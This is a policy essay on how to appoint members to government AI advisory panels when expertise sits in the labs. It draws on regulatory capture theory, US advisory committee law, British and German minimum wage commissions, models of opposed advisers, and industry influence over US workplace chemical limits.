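# Appointment rules for AI advisory bodies when the expertise sits inside the labs

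## Appointment models, capture and where AI expertise sits

An advisory body is a panel that gives a government or an international organisation advice it need not follow. Ministers and agencies turn to such panels for decisions on matters that the people they regulate understand better than they do, such as whether a drug is safe or how much solvent a factory worker can breathe without harm. Governments are now setting up panels for advanced AI. Frontier developers (labs), the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, hold much of the knowledge these panels need. People from the labs know the technology best but also have the most to gain or lose from the advice, while people with no stake in it may be relying on whatever the labs chose to publish.

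The United States faced this problem in October 2026. President Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force has 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology. After its first official meeting, it agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, whose members are mostly technology executives (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (tools that can serve both research and weapons), and "model control and accountability". The last topic is largely about how far the technology industry should answer for what it builds. The council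 may well give good advice on it, but if it finds the risk to be mild, readers will have trouble telling whether that is true or the council was lenient.

### Three models, four decisions

Governments mostly fill advisory seats in one of three ways. Nomination by organisation lets named organisations, such as a trade union federation or an academy of sciences, choose members or propose them to an official who appoints them. A tripartite body has seats for two opposed interests, usually employers and workers, and for a third group that is independent or comes from government. Ministerial appointment lets a minister, president or other executive official select the members, with or without an open call for candidates. The models overlap in practice. For example, a minister may sign the letters of appointment for a tripartite body after unions and employers have supplied the names.

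Because of that overlap, it helps to separate four decisions that a founding law can settle differently: who nominates members, who appoints them, in what capacity they serve, and who can remove them. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) collects examples from US statutes. For an advisory committee on earthquake studies, outsiders nominate and an official appoints: the director of the US Geological Survey selects up to ten members, but must seek and duly consider recommendations from the National Academy of Sciences and professional societies. An official also appoints the commission that advises on the Gettysburg battlefield park, but several of its seats belong to particular local governments, and the members in those seats speak for those governments. The president appoints a board on toxic substances and worker health after consulting organisations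 with expertise in the field, and its membership must balance scientists, doctors and claimants. Nothing in the quoted wording lets the claimants choose their own spokesperson, although the balance of three groups resembles a tripartite body.

What counts as a conflict of interest depends on the capacity in which a member serves. Representative members speak for an organisation or interest, while members who serve in a personal capacity must give their own judgement. A union official on a tripartite body is expected to argue the union's case, but doing so on a panel of independent experts would break the panel's terms.

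Removal tends to get the least attention, although an official who can dismiss members or decline to renew them can influence their advice long after the appointment. On one US committee on veterans, the secretary sets members' terms, up to two years, and decides whether to reappoint them. Officials can also abolish the whole body. Stuessy and Marchsteiner describe a 2019 executive order that required agencies to close at least a third of the committees that existed at the agencies' discretion; a 1993 order had imposed a similar requirement. An organisation that can recall its own nominee has the same kind of influence over that member.

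### What counts as capture

Most appointment rules stem from a fear of capture, in which a regulated industry steadily bends public decisions away from the public interest and towards its own. Scholars usually trace the idea to the economist George Stigler's article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. Stigler observed that the state can forbid, compel, tax and subsidise, and that firms have good reason to want those powers used in their favour. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His classic examples were weight limits for trucks and occupational licences, which have a public rationale but also hold back competitors.

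The theory was so persuasive that people began to diagnose capture too readily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that scholars had done so on thin evidence. Stigler had recommended inferring a regulation's purpose from who gains and who loses by it. But every regulation leaves somebody better off, so a search for winners will almost certainly find some. Carpenter and Moss also re-examine an often-cited letter from 1892, in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney argued that such a commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. The letter is evidence of what one interested observer expected, but it doesn't show what the Commission went on to do.

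Their own definition requires that regulation move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should accordingly do the following:

- set out an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute;
- show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry;
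- show that the industry acted on purpose to bring about the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Showing that firms had a motive, or that they benefited, is not enough to meet the last test. Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public still gains from the regulation, though less than it should, while under strong capture it would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime. They add a form that Stigler had not emphasised, corrosive capture, in which firms get rules loosened or left unenforced instead of obtaining rules that keep rivals out.

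This is a very high standard for diagnosing capture. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in New Rambler Review, notes that the editors, Carpenter and Moss, concede in a footnote that perhaps no single case meets it without controversy. The nearest is the defunct Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline business. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real capture, but they think people far more often see capture where there is none.

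An advisory body makes no rules, so the tests for capture need a slight adjustment to look for a shift in its advice and then in the decisions that follow. By that standard, the membership of the President's Council does not by itself prove capture. If a president picked executives because he admired them, without any lobbying, there would be a conflict of interest but not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. But people drafting appointment rules cannot wait for proof, so the practical question for them is which routes of influence a given rule leaves open.

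Money is the obvious route to capture, in the form of donations, grants or consultancy fees, and researchers have measured its association with votes on US drug advisory committees. Career prospects are a less visible route. Carpenter and Moss mention a US telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a run of industry-friendly decisions and left a little over a year later for a vice-presidency at a regulated company. They regard capture there as plausible but unproved. A third route is control of information, since officials can only weigh what reaches them. The fourth is shared outlook, or cultural capture, which works through common background, status and assumptions rather than payment, and which the person affected may not notice. A declaration of interests (a member's statement of jobs, payments, shares and other ties) reveals a good deal of the money and some of the career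 ties, but does very little about control of information or shared outlook.

### What experts said about AI policy

That gap matters because experts on AI policy rank information and agenda-setting among the most important mechanisms of influence. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews, one with a group, in January and February 2024. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics and other researchers, six with people in US civil society, and four with think-tank staff in the EU and the UK. The team did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a table of influence mechanisms, could add to it, and said which ones mattered most in AI policy at the time.

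| Route | Interviews naming it (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering debate towards some harms and away from others; offering company policies as the default standard |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, briefings, trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Research funding; dependence on company computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models; publicising favourable cases |
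| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Deference to executives and to "the builders" |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence on policy by way of the press |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, speaking invitations |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delay in standards-setting bodies |
| Information overload | 1 | More comments than officials can assess |

Interviewees disagreed about the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and industry. Some saw no major problem yet, while others expected one as soon as binding rules arrived. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, saying that few credible leaders on AI policy have no industry ties and no wish to work in industry after government. If that is right, barring everyone who has worked in a lab or is likely to would leave few credible candidates. Another interviewee observed that companies can support people who already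 hold views that suit them, without paying anyone to change their mind. The methods interviewees described include endowed professorships and seats on company advisory boards. A declaration of interests would list the professorship but would not show whether the funding or the opinion came first.

A majority of interviewees worried that rules would be too weak or absent. This is also the reverse of the outcome Stigler described, in which companies use regulation against competitors. Only three interviewees discussed that outcome, and one of them thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

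The study by Wei and colleagues is useful for identifying possible routes to capture, but it does not measure how far policy actually moved. The sample is small and was recruited partly by convenience, and the counts record what experts considered important. No general-purpose AI regulation was in force in the US, the UK or the EU at the time. Most interviewees did not think that US policy was captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it was.

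*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a later study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, counted cases instead of opinions, using 100 news stories published around the negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. It found 249 cases that fit patterns of capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Among the most common patterns was "narrative capture", typically the claim that regulation stifles innovation, which agrees with the interviews about the importance of framing. However, news stories are bound to over-represent public argument, since private meetings and job offers seldom reach the press. A case that fits a pattern also only partly meets Carpenter and Moss's tests.

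One objection to focusing on industry comes from *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and that teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies, whose livelihoods AI threatens, will also try to sway a regulator. Carpenter and Moss likewise allow that unions or activists can capture a regulator. A panel without lab employees is therefore not automatically neutral. But the labs differ from these other interests because officials need them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers recognise their own ignorance and turn to those with expertise, chiefly the dominant technology companies, which are not disinterested.

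### Where the expertise sits

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies on their own produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%, while universities on their own produced one. Five came from collaborations between the two. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The list is hand-picked and not meant to be a census, but correcting a fair number of omissions would still leave companies far ahead.

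Model counts are also a rough guide to talent, in the narrow sense of people with first-hand experience of training such systems, because people mostly gain that experience at organisations that train them. These people do not all think alike. IFP, a US think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A sceptic could reply that pacing would bind rivals too, so supporting it may not go against their companies' interests. Even so, having worked at a lab is a poor predictor of what someone will say about risk.

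Computing power is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. However, it judged in May 2026 that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. It put OpenAI's capacity at the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a tenth of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million. Governments own little of the rest. State-backed "sovereign AI" projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies appear to own most of these projects. Keeping up is also expensive. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

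Some, but not all, knowledge about AI is held inside the companies. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training duration of several of their largest systems. Outsiders cannot test a model that its developer has not released or shared with them, and they see a company's internal record of incidents and near misses only where the company publishes it or the law obliges the company to hand it over. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees spoke of "stonewalling or slow-walking" in response to official inquiries.

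Outside researchers can nevertheless learn a great deal. Customers and academics can probe the behaviour of any model offered through an online interface, and developers offered 45 of the 95 models this way. Analysts can estimate the computing power used in a training run even when the developer doesn't disclose it. Researchers can also study the inner workings of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 these have trailed the best closed models by only four months, though that comparison does not cover unreleased models.

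The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), loss of control, or even cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear capability. The framework would leave CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, to develop these methods later with the firms whose models it would evaluate.

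So the argument that a panel needs lab employees because only they understand the technology is weaker than it sounds, since people outside the labs share much of that knowledge and could serve instead. An employee's secret knowledge covers only one company's methods, which the employee very likely has a duty to keep confidential, and doesn't include competitors' incident files.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

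US law has dealt with the general problem since 1972, when Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Committees had multiplied with little public scrutiny, and a Senate report warned of "subjective influence not in the public interest". The Act covers committees that the president or an agency establishes or uses and that have at least one member from outside the federal government. Stuessy and Marchsteiner counted 1,021 of them in the 2023 fiscal year. Their advice cannot be binding, and they must generally meet in public and let the public inspect their records. The Act does not cover bodies made up wholly of federal employees, or groups that officials assemble to hear each participant's individual advice. Officials can therefore consult developers one at a time without triggering the Act.

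The Act's central rule on membership requires each committee to be "fairly balanced", both in its members' viewpoints and in relation to the functions it has to perform. The Act sets no quotas or appointment procedure. Under the rules as Stuessy and Marchsteiner described them in March 2024, an agency that sets up a committee at its own discretion must submit a balance plan explaining how it will find candidates, which viewpoints it wants and who will check the result. Committees mandated by a statute or presidential order don't need a plan, though the administration recommends one, and whoever drafts their founding document decides what balance means. The President's Council rests on an executive order, so the president who picks its members has also had the main say in what balance means there. The reference to functions gives a government more discretion, because it can always say that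 a technical task calls for technical people.

The Act has much stronger effects once officials decide in what capacity a member serves. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) sets out the two main categories for outsiders. A special government employee works for the government for up to 130 days in any 365, paid or unpaid, and must use their own best judgement, free from conflicts of interest. These members file financial disclosures and, if there is a conflict, negotiate a remedy with the agency, such as recusal (withdrawing from the matter). A representative gives the view of an outside body or a recognisable group, such as an industry, a union or environmentalists. Under the guidance, representatives are expected to be biased. They are not government employees, so they file no disclosure under the ethics statute, and agencies do not review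 them for conflicts of interest.

An engineer from an AI lab could do the same work on a panel as a special government employee, with a full ethics review, or as a representative, with none. If the panel's founding document does not specify which, agency officials decide, considering among other things whether the member is paid and speaks for the government. ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2011), a recommendation from the federal agency that advises on administrative procedure, calls for special government employees when an agency wants individual expert advice and representatives when it wants the views of those with a stake in the outcome. GAO's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2008), testimony from the office that audits the executive for Congress, reported that the rule-makers had clarified their guidance on GAO's earlier advice, but that some agencies still appeared to be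 appointing representatives where they should have used special government employees.

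## Minimum wage commissions in Britain and Germany

Britain and Germany each have a standing commission that recommends the national minimum wage. Both commissions include academics and people from the employers' and workers' sides. In Britain, ministers choose all the members, who serve in a personal capacity. In Germany, the employer and union federations name the voting members, and the academics may speak but not vote. Because the two commissions do nearly the same job, comparing them offers a rare chance to see the effects of appointment rules. But the comparison can't settle much on its own, because it covers only two countries and their traditions of wage bargaining are quite different.

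### Britain's Low Pay Commission

The Secretary of State appoints the chair and eight other members of Britain's Low Pay Commission. *The Low Pay Commission*, a schedule to the National Minimum Wage Act 1998, requires the minister to consider the balance between members with knowledge of or interest in workers' affairs, members with knowledge of or interest in employers' affairs, and members with other relevant knowledge. The minister judges how much balance is enough. The schedule's membership rules give unions and employers' bodies no right to nominate members. Under those rules, the minister can remove a member for bankruptcy, for missing two or more meetings in a row without the commission's approval, or for being, in the minister's opinion, "unable or unfit" to do the job.

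Ministers have nevertheless appointed federation officials to the Low Pay Commission. In 2007, according to Personnel Today's *Four new members appointed to Low Pay Commission*, the trade and industry secretary appointed a director of the CBI, the main employers' federation, and the deputy general secretary of the TUC, the union federation. The head of a retail union and the chief executive of a gambling company joined at the same time. All four sat as individuals. The Commission (2014) has explained that its members do not represent any interest group, whatever their background.

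The recruitment criteria also favour compromise. A UK government advertisement for three worker members and one employer member asked every candidate for both independence of mind and the ability to "work to achieve a shared consensus and accept collective responsibility". Someone who wanted the seat in order to press the union's pay demands without compromise would be a poor fit.

Each year the government sends the commission a remit. The commission collects evidence and reports in the autumn, and the new rates start on 1 April. Ministers can reject the advice. In 2025 the commission submitted its recommendations on 27 October, and the government announced on 25 November that it had accepted them (Low Pay Commission, 2026).

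Britain's Low Pay Commission includes people from both unions and employers, yet its members have agreed their recommendations unanimously every year since 1998, according to its report *The National Minimum Wage in 2026* (2026). For part of that period, they had less to disagree about. Cominetti (2026), in *It's good to be flexible*, points out that since 2015 the adult rate had followed targets set by the government, so the commission was no longer weighing workers' pay against the risk to jobs. In 2025 a change in how statisticians sampled high earners raised the measured median wage, and because the remit was rigid, this raised the minimum wage too.

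In 2026 the government loosened the commission's remit, making two-thirds of median pay a "key reference point" rather than a fixed requirement. Keeping to two-thirds would have meant a rise of 5.7% for April 2027. The commission instead recommended 3.9%, which takes the adult rate to £13.21, and paused the planned convergence of youth rates with the adult rate. The government announced the new rates in late October.

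Ministers can also influence the commission by leaving seats empty. In October 2025, the chair wrote in the Low Pay Commission's *LPC advice to Government on 2026 minimum wage rates* that its recommendations were the first from a full commission since October 2022. Nothing suggests that anyone left the seats vacant on purpose, but a federation with its own right to nominate members would have had a reason to fill them sooner.

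### Germany's Minimum Wage Commission

The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Stärkung der Tarifautonomie* (2014), which introduced a national minimum wage of €8.50 an hour from 2015, sets out the German procedure. Every five years the federal government appoints three voting members proposed by the employers' federations and three proposed by the union federations. If a side proposes too many people, the government chooses among them according to the importance of the federations that proposed them. If a side proposes no one, the government picks people from that side's associations, so neither side can stop the commission from forming by refusing to propose members.

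The two sides propose the chair jointly. If they cannot agree, each side proposes a chair, the two chairs alternate after each decision, and a draw settles who goes first. Each side also nominates one academic, who should not work for a federation, a union, an employers' association or an institute run by one of them. The academics take part in the discussions, which are closed to the public, but cannot vote.

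Every two years the German commission must decide on a new rate by simple majority. The chair abstains at first. If the vote is tied three to three, the chair proposes a compromise, and votes only if that also fails to win a majority. The government can then make the result binding by regulation. In *Zur Unabhängigkeit der Mindestlohnkommission* (2024), the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the parliament's research service, explain that the government may adopt or decline the commission's figure but may not change it, and cannot issue a regulation without a figure from the commission. The commission is therefore stronger than an ordinary advisory body. The research service also stresses that members are not bound by instructions from anyone, including the organisations they belong to. However, a federation that dislikes how its nominee voted can propose someone else when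 the five-year term ends.

These rules do not bind the German parliament. In June 2022 it bypassed the commission with a law that raised the minimum wage from €10.45 to €12 from October and suspended the normal procedure for that round.

In its next decision, in June 2023, the commission adopted the chair's compromise of €12.41 for 2024 and €12.82 for 2025 against the votes of the union side, whose members attached a dissent (Mindestlohnkommission, 2023). They wanted at least €13.50 to make up for inflation. They also objected that the majority had applied the rise in collectively agreed wages to the old €10.45 and then added parliament's €1.55, instead of starting from €12. The published figures imply that this choice of base lowered the minimum wage by about 6 cents an hour in 2024 and 12 cents in 2025. The unions' demand was much further than that from the compromise, so the base can't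 have been the main issue. The dispute over it was partly about whether parliament's intervention counted.

The decision was the first carried only by the employers and the chair, according to the Green group in parliament (Grüne Bundestagsfraktion, 2023). The union federation DGB complained that the employers and the chair had pushed through a completely inadequate increase (*Mindestlohnanpassung bringt Kaufkraftverluste*, 2023).

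More political pressure came in September 2024, when the labour minister wrote to the commission that he expected it to use 60% of the median wage, the level mentioned in an EU directive, as a guide. Employer members felt patronised, according to press reports that the research service cites. Yet in January 2025 a newly appointed commission added that reference value to its rules of procedure, alongside the growth of collectively agreed wages. *Zum Entwurf einer Reform des Mindestlohngesetzes* (2025), from Germany's institute for employment research (IAB), notes that the rules allow departures in special economic circumstances.

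In June 2025 the commission voted unanimously for a minimum wage of €13.90 from January 2026 and €14.60 from January 2027. According to the DGB's *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Gewerkschaftsbundes anlässlich der öffentlichen Anhörung zum Mindestlohn* (2026), the agreement took hard bargaining and another compromise from the chair. The federation put the two steps at 57.5% and 60.4% of the April 2025 median wage, percentages that will fall slightly as wages grow. Berlinboxx's *Mindestlohn steigt, aber nicht wie gedacht* reports that an employers' representative called the result a "decent compromise" but thought the second step very high, and that the labour minister said she would have liked more but would adopt it.

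The 2027 increase is going ahead. The Greens and the Left have introduced motions to raise the minimum wage by law and reform how the commission decides. At a parliamentary hearing in January 2026, the employers' federation, BDA, opposed the motions in *Staatliche Eingriffe in den Mindestlohn sind Gift für die Tarifautonomie* ("State intervention in the minimum wage is poison for free collective bargaining", 2026). The commission's next regular decision is due by the end of June 2027.

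### What the appointment rules explain

The appointment rules help explain how members express disagreement. Germany's union and employer federations choose people to bargain for them, the two blocs are equal in size, and the law provides for a deadlock. One side can therefore lose a vote, and when the unions lost one in 2023, they published their reasons alongside the decision. Britain's ministers choose people who are willing to agree. A British worker member who thinks the rate is too low has to decide whether to break a record of unanimity that goes back to 1998, and the minister decides on reappointment. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a unanimous decision reflects real or reluctant agreement.

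The appointment rules do not explain why Germany's commission split in 2023 and agreed in 2025, since the federations held the same nomination rights both times. When it split, inflation had reached 6.9% the year before, and parliament had just overruled the commission. By 2025 the two sides had agreed in advance on what to measure the wage against. Britain did not get its consensus by keeping the federations out, as the CBI and TUC appointments of 2007 show. Government targets can't fully explain that consensus either, because the unanimity began 17 years before the targets did.

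The rules also did less than one might hope to limit government influence. Both commissions ended up guided by a share of the median wage that politicians had urged on them. The British government applied this pressure quietly, through the commission's remit. The German government could neither choose the voting members nor edit their decision, so its pressure was public, through an act of parliament and a minister's letter that reached the newspapers. Having organisations nominate members did not prevent the interference, but it made it easier to see. Anyone designing an AI panel should consider who writes its questions at least as carefully as how its members are chosen.

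### Why opposed advisers can reveal more than one

Economists have a separate argument for seating opponents together, based on information rather than fairness. It starts from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which analyzes how much a decision-maker can learn from an adviser who knows something the decision-maker doesn't and wants a somewhat different decision. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the decision-maker knows which way the adviser leans.

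Suppose that the best minimum wage lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every point equally likely. The government wants to set the wage at that point, and its loss grows with the square of the miss. A union adviser knows the right point but would like the wage to be higher by an amount *b*, the bias. If the government took exact figures at face value, the adviser would add *b* to each one. The government would expect this and stop believing exact figures. It can still believe a vague statement such as "low", "middling" or "high", provided that the ranges are drawn so that the adviser never gains by naming the wrong one.

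With *b* = 0.05, at most three such statements are possible. The ranges run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1, and the government picks the middle of the range it hears (0.07, 0.30 or 0.73). If the true value is 0.13, on the first border, the adviser would like the government to pick 0.18. That is equally far from 0.07 and 0.30, so the adviser gains nothing by misreporting the range. Each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.2, because the government discounts high claims more heavily. With *b* = 0.25, the second range would have to be wider than the first by 1, the length of the whole scale, so the adviser can convey nothing.

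Vijay Krishna and John Morgan added a second adviser in *A Model of Expertise* (2001). Both advisers know the truth, and the second speaks after hearing the first. Krishna and Morgan found that if both are biased in the same direction, the government does no better than if it consulted only the less biased one, but if they are biased in opposite directions, the second can act as a check on the first.

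In the same example, suppose the union wants 0.25 more than the right wage and the employers want 0.25 less. The union names a figure of 0.5 or above, or just says "low". The employers may accept a named figure or answer with another at least 0.5 below it, and the government adopts their answer. If the right wage is 0.6 and the union says so, the employers, who want 0.35, gain nothing by objecting, because their highest possible counter-offer is 0.1, which is just as far from 0.35. If the union claims 0.85 instead, the employers can answer 0.35 and get exactly what they want. The union therefore does better by telling the truth. The government learns the exact right wage if it is in the upper half of the scale and otherwise learns only that it is in the lower half, whereas either adviser alone would have told it nothing.

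| Who informs or decides | Typical error, bias 0.05 | Typical error, bias 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| One adviser | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| The adviser decides alone | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Two opposed advisers | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The errors are root mean squares calculated from the example, assuming the most informative arrangement for one adviser and the arrangement just described for two. The third row shows that, at these levels of bias, a government that can consult only one interested expert would do better to let that expert decide, because the expert's bias adds less error than the information lost when the expert only advises. Consulting two opposed advisers gives smaller errors still, and the government keeps control of the decision.

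The result depends on strong assumptions. Both advisers must know the full truth, the government must know how biased each one is, and the advisers must not collude. The government must also be willing to believe a counter-claim that neither adviser makes if the arrangement works. The benefit shrinks as the biases grow, and in this arrangement it disappears once each adviser's preferred answer is 0.5 away from the right one.

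Wage commissions are also an imperfect test of the theory. They work mostly from public official statistics, and their members bargain and vote as well as inform. Their record is better evidence of whether opponents can reach a settlement than of whether they make each other honest.

### Opposed seats on an AI panel

An AI panel might have to decide how capable a model may become before its developer must submit it to outside testing. The labs will tend to want a high threshold. The theory helps only if at least one panel member wants a lower one and knows enough to catch an inflated claim.

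Workers and employers are clearly opposed on wages, because each extra euro paid to a worker comes from the employer. AI labs have several possible opponents. Trade unions care about jobs and workplace surveillance, writers and musicians about the use of their material, and safety organisations about accidents and misuse. These groups oppose the labs on different questions and may side with them on others. A construction union, for example, can have good reasons to welcome data centres. A group that opposes the labs on copyright is also not necessarily a useful check on their claims about biological weapons.

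Comparable knowledge is the harder condition to meet. A well-funded opponent could come fairly close to matching a lab representative's knowledge of how a released model behaves, but would have to guess about unreleased models and internal incident reports. If a lab says that its records contain nothing alarming, a union official who has not seen them can only express doubt, and the government cannot tell whether that doubt is well-founded or habitual. Opposed seats would therefore give the panel little information beyond the disagreement itself unless both sides had access to the documents.

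Rival labs have the technical knowledge, and an engineer from one company can often tell whether another company's account of its training methods is plausible. But competitors mostly lean the same way on the question that matters most to a regulator, how heavy the obligations should be. Krishna and Morgan found no benefit from a second adviser in that case. Rivals do disagree on narrower matters. A company that publishes its models' weights and one that keeps them secret will disagree about rules for open release, and a lab may be glad to point out that a competitor's safety test is weak. A panel can learn from these disagreements, but it would be a mistake to count three labs as three independent views.

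Unions can make a case for seats without matching the expertise of the labs' engineers, because they know things that the labs don't, such as what happens when an employer uses a model to rank job applicants or set the pace in a warehouse. Their members also have to live with the results. Unions can also put subjects on the agenda. Agenda-setting was the route of industry influence that came up most often in Wei and colleagues' interviews, and it works best when nobody in the room is there to object. Civil society groups can make much the same case for patients, consumers or people harmed by automated decisions. The lack of seats for workers on Canada's AI council is therefore a real gap. The EU gives outside interests a place in a stakeholder forum, which is separate from its scientific panel.

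The German experience also offers a practical argument for appointing interested parties. After the 2025 compromise, the employer and union federations both defended the result in public, although neither side had got what it wanted. A panel of academics could have proposed the same figures, but without securing the federations' consent.

There are serious arguments against copying this system, though. Germany's law relies on federations that everyone recognises as speaking for employers and workers. No such body speaks for the people whom AI may affect, so somebody would have to decide which groups can nominate members. If a minister decides, much of the protection against the minister is lost. Negotiation is also less suited to questions of fact. A wage halfway between two demands may be sensible, but whether an AI model can help a novice make a pathogen is a factual question, and negotiating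 over it is more likely to produce a vague answer than a correct one.

Tripartite seats also have a drawback, since the labs would be the opposing interest and would hold voting seats by right. Under the German rules, unions and civil society might win three votes but would also give the labs three votes and an equal say in choosing the chair. That say matters because the chair can decide the outcome, as in 2023, when the two blocs deadlocked and the chair's proposal became the result.

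Seats for opposing interests are probably better used on questions of who should bear a burden or a risk, such as how employers may use AI to manage staff. For technical findings, the more useful part of the German design is each federation's right to nominate an academic it does not employ. An AI panel could give unions and civil society groups the same right, along with money for staff and access to the documents that the labs' own experts have seen. The panel would then include an informed opponent without a bloc of industry votes to balance it.

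## Workplace chemical limits and the firms' own scientists

Denying industry a vote may do little to limit its influence, because non-voting participants can still supply the evidence and write the first draft. This happened on the US committee that recommended limits for chemicals in workplace air. The case is probably the closest older parallel to AI, since chemical companies held most of the toxicity data and employed many of the people who could interpret it.

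The committee belongs to the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a voluntary association that has no formal ties to the US government despite its name. ISHN's *Defining the science of occupational and environmental health* dates the committee to 1941 and its first list, of 148 limits, to 1946. The association calls its limits threshold limit values. Each is the concentration in air to which it believes nearly all workers can be exposed day after day without harm.

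The limits were only advice, but governments relied on them heavily. After Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, almost the whole 1968 list became enforceable federal law. West Germany, Britain, Japan and many other countries also based their lists on it.

### Who wrote the limits

To set a limit, the committee assigned the substance to one person, who reviewed the evidence and drafted the "documentation", a written case for a particular figure. The committee discussed the draft, published the figure as an intended change so that outsiders could comment, and later adopted, revised or dropped it.

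The committee's first members were federal, state and local officials, and academics and industry consultants joined within a few years. Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, describe how company employees also joined. A toxicologist from Dow Chemical became a liaison member in 1970, with a colleague, Theodore Torkelson, as his alternate, and James Morgan of DuPont followed in 1972. The association listed these company employees as consultants and said they did not officially vote. But the committee's minutes for 1972 to 1976 show that they had primary responsibility for documentation on their own employers' major products. Torkelson and Morgan also held two of the four seats on a new subcommittee on carcinogens.

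In a fuller count, Castleman and Ziem (1994) reported in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists* that the committee had, over the years, assigned more than 40 Dow products to Torkelson and another 20 DuPont products to DuPont employees. The association replied that the full committee approved every limit and was collectively responsible for it. However, a typical meeting covered 20 to 30 substances, and the members were unpaid volunteers with their own documentation to prepare. Few of them could have found a study that the drafter had left out, so the drafter's choice of evidence mattered a great deal.

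Vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, is the most revealing case. In the mid-1960s its limit was 500 parts per million (ppm). Torkelson had recommended 50 ppm based on animal tests he published in 1961, and a scientist at the oil company Esso recommended the same limit, largely because of those tests. In 1966 the committee's chairman, Herbert Stokinger, met some 50 company representatives, who told him that 50 ppm might be too low. The committee then followed Torkelson's suggestion to put off the change and wait for more experience. In 1971 it lowered the limit to 200 ppm, citing unpublished Dow findings of liver problems in workers. Torkelson took over responsibility for the substance that same year.

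In 1974 it emerged that vinyl chloride workers had died of a rare liver cancer and that the gas caused similar tumours in animals at 50 ppm. The federal regulator, OSHA, set a limit of 1 ppm later that year. The industry met it and was soon growing again. The committee did not adopt a new figure, 5 ppm, until 1977.

Company scientists had twice supported the stricter figure of 50 ppm, so they did not always argue for lenient limits. Their published work was useful to the committee, but when companies objected to its implications, nobody on the committee had both the data and a reason to insist on them. Unions received only occasional offers of a seat, and a lone union hygienist would have faced company staff with far greater technical resources. The theory of opposed advisers requires evenly informed opponents, and these would have been far from even.

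### Evidence nobody else could read

Castleman and Ziem checked the association's 1986 documentation for every chemical to find limits that depended on letters, internal reports and other unpublished communications from companies. They judged this material important for 89 substances and the only basis for another 15, together more than a sixth of the chemicals listed. They acknowledged that deciding what counted as "important" took judgement and that different experts would have drawn up slightly different lists.

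They then looked for the originals in the association's records, in government files and at the companies, but found written copies of far fewer than half. Stokinger admitted that some of the information had reached him only by telephone.

The surviving material was often thin. For ethylenimine, which caused cancer in animals, the committee noted that "industrial experience has been good". The only basis for this was a letter from a Dow doctor, who wrote that his counterpart at the German company BASF had told him by telephone about a study of 144 workers. No one appears to have published the study. The committee dropped ethylenimine from its list of experimental carcinogens after 1974.

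The documentation for another compound cited a DuPont test in which none of six rats died. It omitted that all six had irritability, weight loss and shrunken testicles. DuPont gave investigators the full report years later, but it is unclear whether the committee had ever received those findings.

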